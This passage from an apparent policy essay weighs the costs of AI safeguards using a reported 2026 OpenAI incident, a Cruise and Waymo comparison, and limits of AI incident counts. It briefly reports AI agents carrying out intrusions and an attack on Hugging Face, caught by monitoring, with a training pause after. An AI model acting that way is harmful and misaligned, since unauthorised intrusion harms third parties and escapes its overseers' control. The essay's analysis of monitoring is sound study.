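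A better way to divide the bill is to ask what OpenAI and others would have paid if it had used its August safeguards from May onwards:

| Cost | With the August safeguards in place from May |
|---|---|
| Investigating the attack, and Hugging Face's repairs | Mostly avoided |
| Moving research to more secure systems | Paid earlier, perhaps more cheaply |
| Monitoring | Paid for about three months longer |
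| Slowing work on Astra | Probably shorter, but not avoided |
| The September pause | Not avoided |

Only the first of these costs clearly came from a lack of safety. Monitoring and secure systems are costs of safety that OpenAI would have had to pay with or without the attack. Astra's hacking ability would have triggered the company's own rule in any case, though better preparation would have left less work to do during the pause.

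The September pause is harder to classify. It happened after the repairs, so the safeguards still had gaps. But the monitoring worked, the agent did little harm, and OpenAI paused anyway. A developer without monitoring might have missed the incident and lost no training time, at least until something worse happened.

The same figures give a rough idea of when monitoring would save the company itself money. In the middle estimate, idle chips in the first pause cost about $60 million, and the investigation might add $10 million. If OpenAI spends $1 billion a year on monitoring $5 billion of computing, it would have to prevent about 14 such incidents a year to break even. If it monitored only its riskiest tests, and these used $200 million of computing a year, monitoring at the same rate would cost $40 million a year and pay for itself by preventing one incident every 21 months.

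This fits the conditional view, in which well-aimed checks save money and broader ones cost more than they save. The result also depends heavily on which costs are counted. The $70 million excludes lost sales, harm to Hugging Face and the possibility of a later attack that does far more damage. But it may be too high, since Astra accounts for part of the first pause. A company could reasonably buy the broader monitoring as insurance against a disaster, even if preventing ordinary incidents never justifies the price.

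### Cruise and Waymo

An incident can cost a company much more when a regulator can take away its permission to operate. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, faced this higher cost after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

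California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016.

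Losing its permits and regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to a California regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report. Together these come to about 0.02% of what GM had spent on Cruise.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was Cruise's main rival in San Francisco. Both got permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides there at any hour. Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025. According to its safety data, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo made this comparison itself, but crashes that serious are hard to hide.

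Waymo has had failures too. It recalled its software four times between February 2024 and December 2025, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains, and drove past stopped school buses. Waymo's software update to stop the school bus violations did not work at first, and the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded more of them. Waymo kept its permits despite these failures.

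Some evidence supports the obvious explanation, that Waymo was careful and Cruise was not. California had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise was planning to expand to many more cities at the time. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response to the October crash blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

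The crash itself is weak evidence that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 0.2 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so they would have had about one over that distance, as Cruise did. At Waymo's rate of about 0.02 per million miles, the expected number would be 0.1, and a company that safe would still have at least one such crash about 10% of the time.

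Money and time could also explain the difference. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and its owner could afford to wait. GM said it withdrew because of the time and resources needed to expand, and because of growing competition. Another robotaxi developer, Argo AI, had no comparable crash but closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

Comparing just two companies can't show whether Waymo fared better than Cruise because of its caution or because of its patient owners, better technology and openness with regulators. Openness may be the best explanation, since Waymo survived several recalls, while California's case against Cruise rested partly on what the company had failed to show regulators. Openness is a form of caution that sacrifices little performance, because telling a regulator the truth about a crash doesn't slow the cars down.

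OpenAI faced no such threat. It needed no permit to train its models, so it decided for itself when to stop and restart. Cruise's customers and owners lost the whole service after one crash, while OpenAI's customers noticed little. The difference comes at least partly from the law and not from how much harm each company did.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The most widely quoted incident figures come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. Its 2026 edition counts 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites this 55% increase as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

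A count of incidents can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell without figures for how much people used AI. If use doubled between the two years, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by a quarter, they rose by 24%. The AI Index takes its counts from the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news reports, so the total also rises when journalists pay more attention.

The entries also differ enormously in size. An attack by 700 agents and a single harmful chatbot answer can each count as one incident. The total doesn't measure financial losses or injuries, and a catastrophe would barely change it.

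Careful companies can raise incident counts. OpenAI found many of its agents' intrusions only because it searched its records after the July attack. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a separate monitor of AI incidents and hazards, made an entry for OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra (OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026)). Using such entries to measure harm would mean counting OpenAI's precaution as harm.
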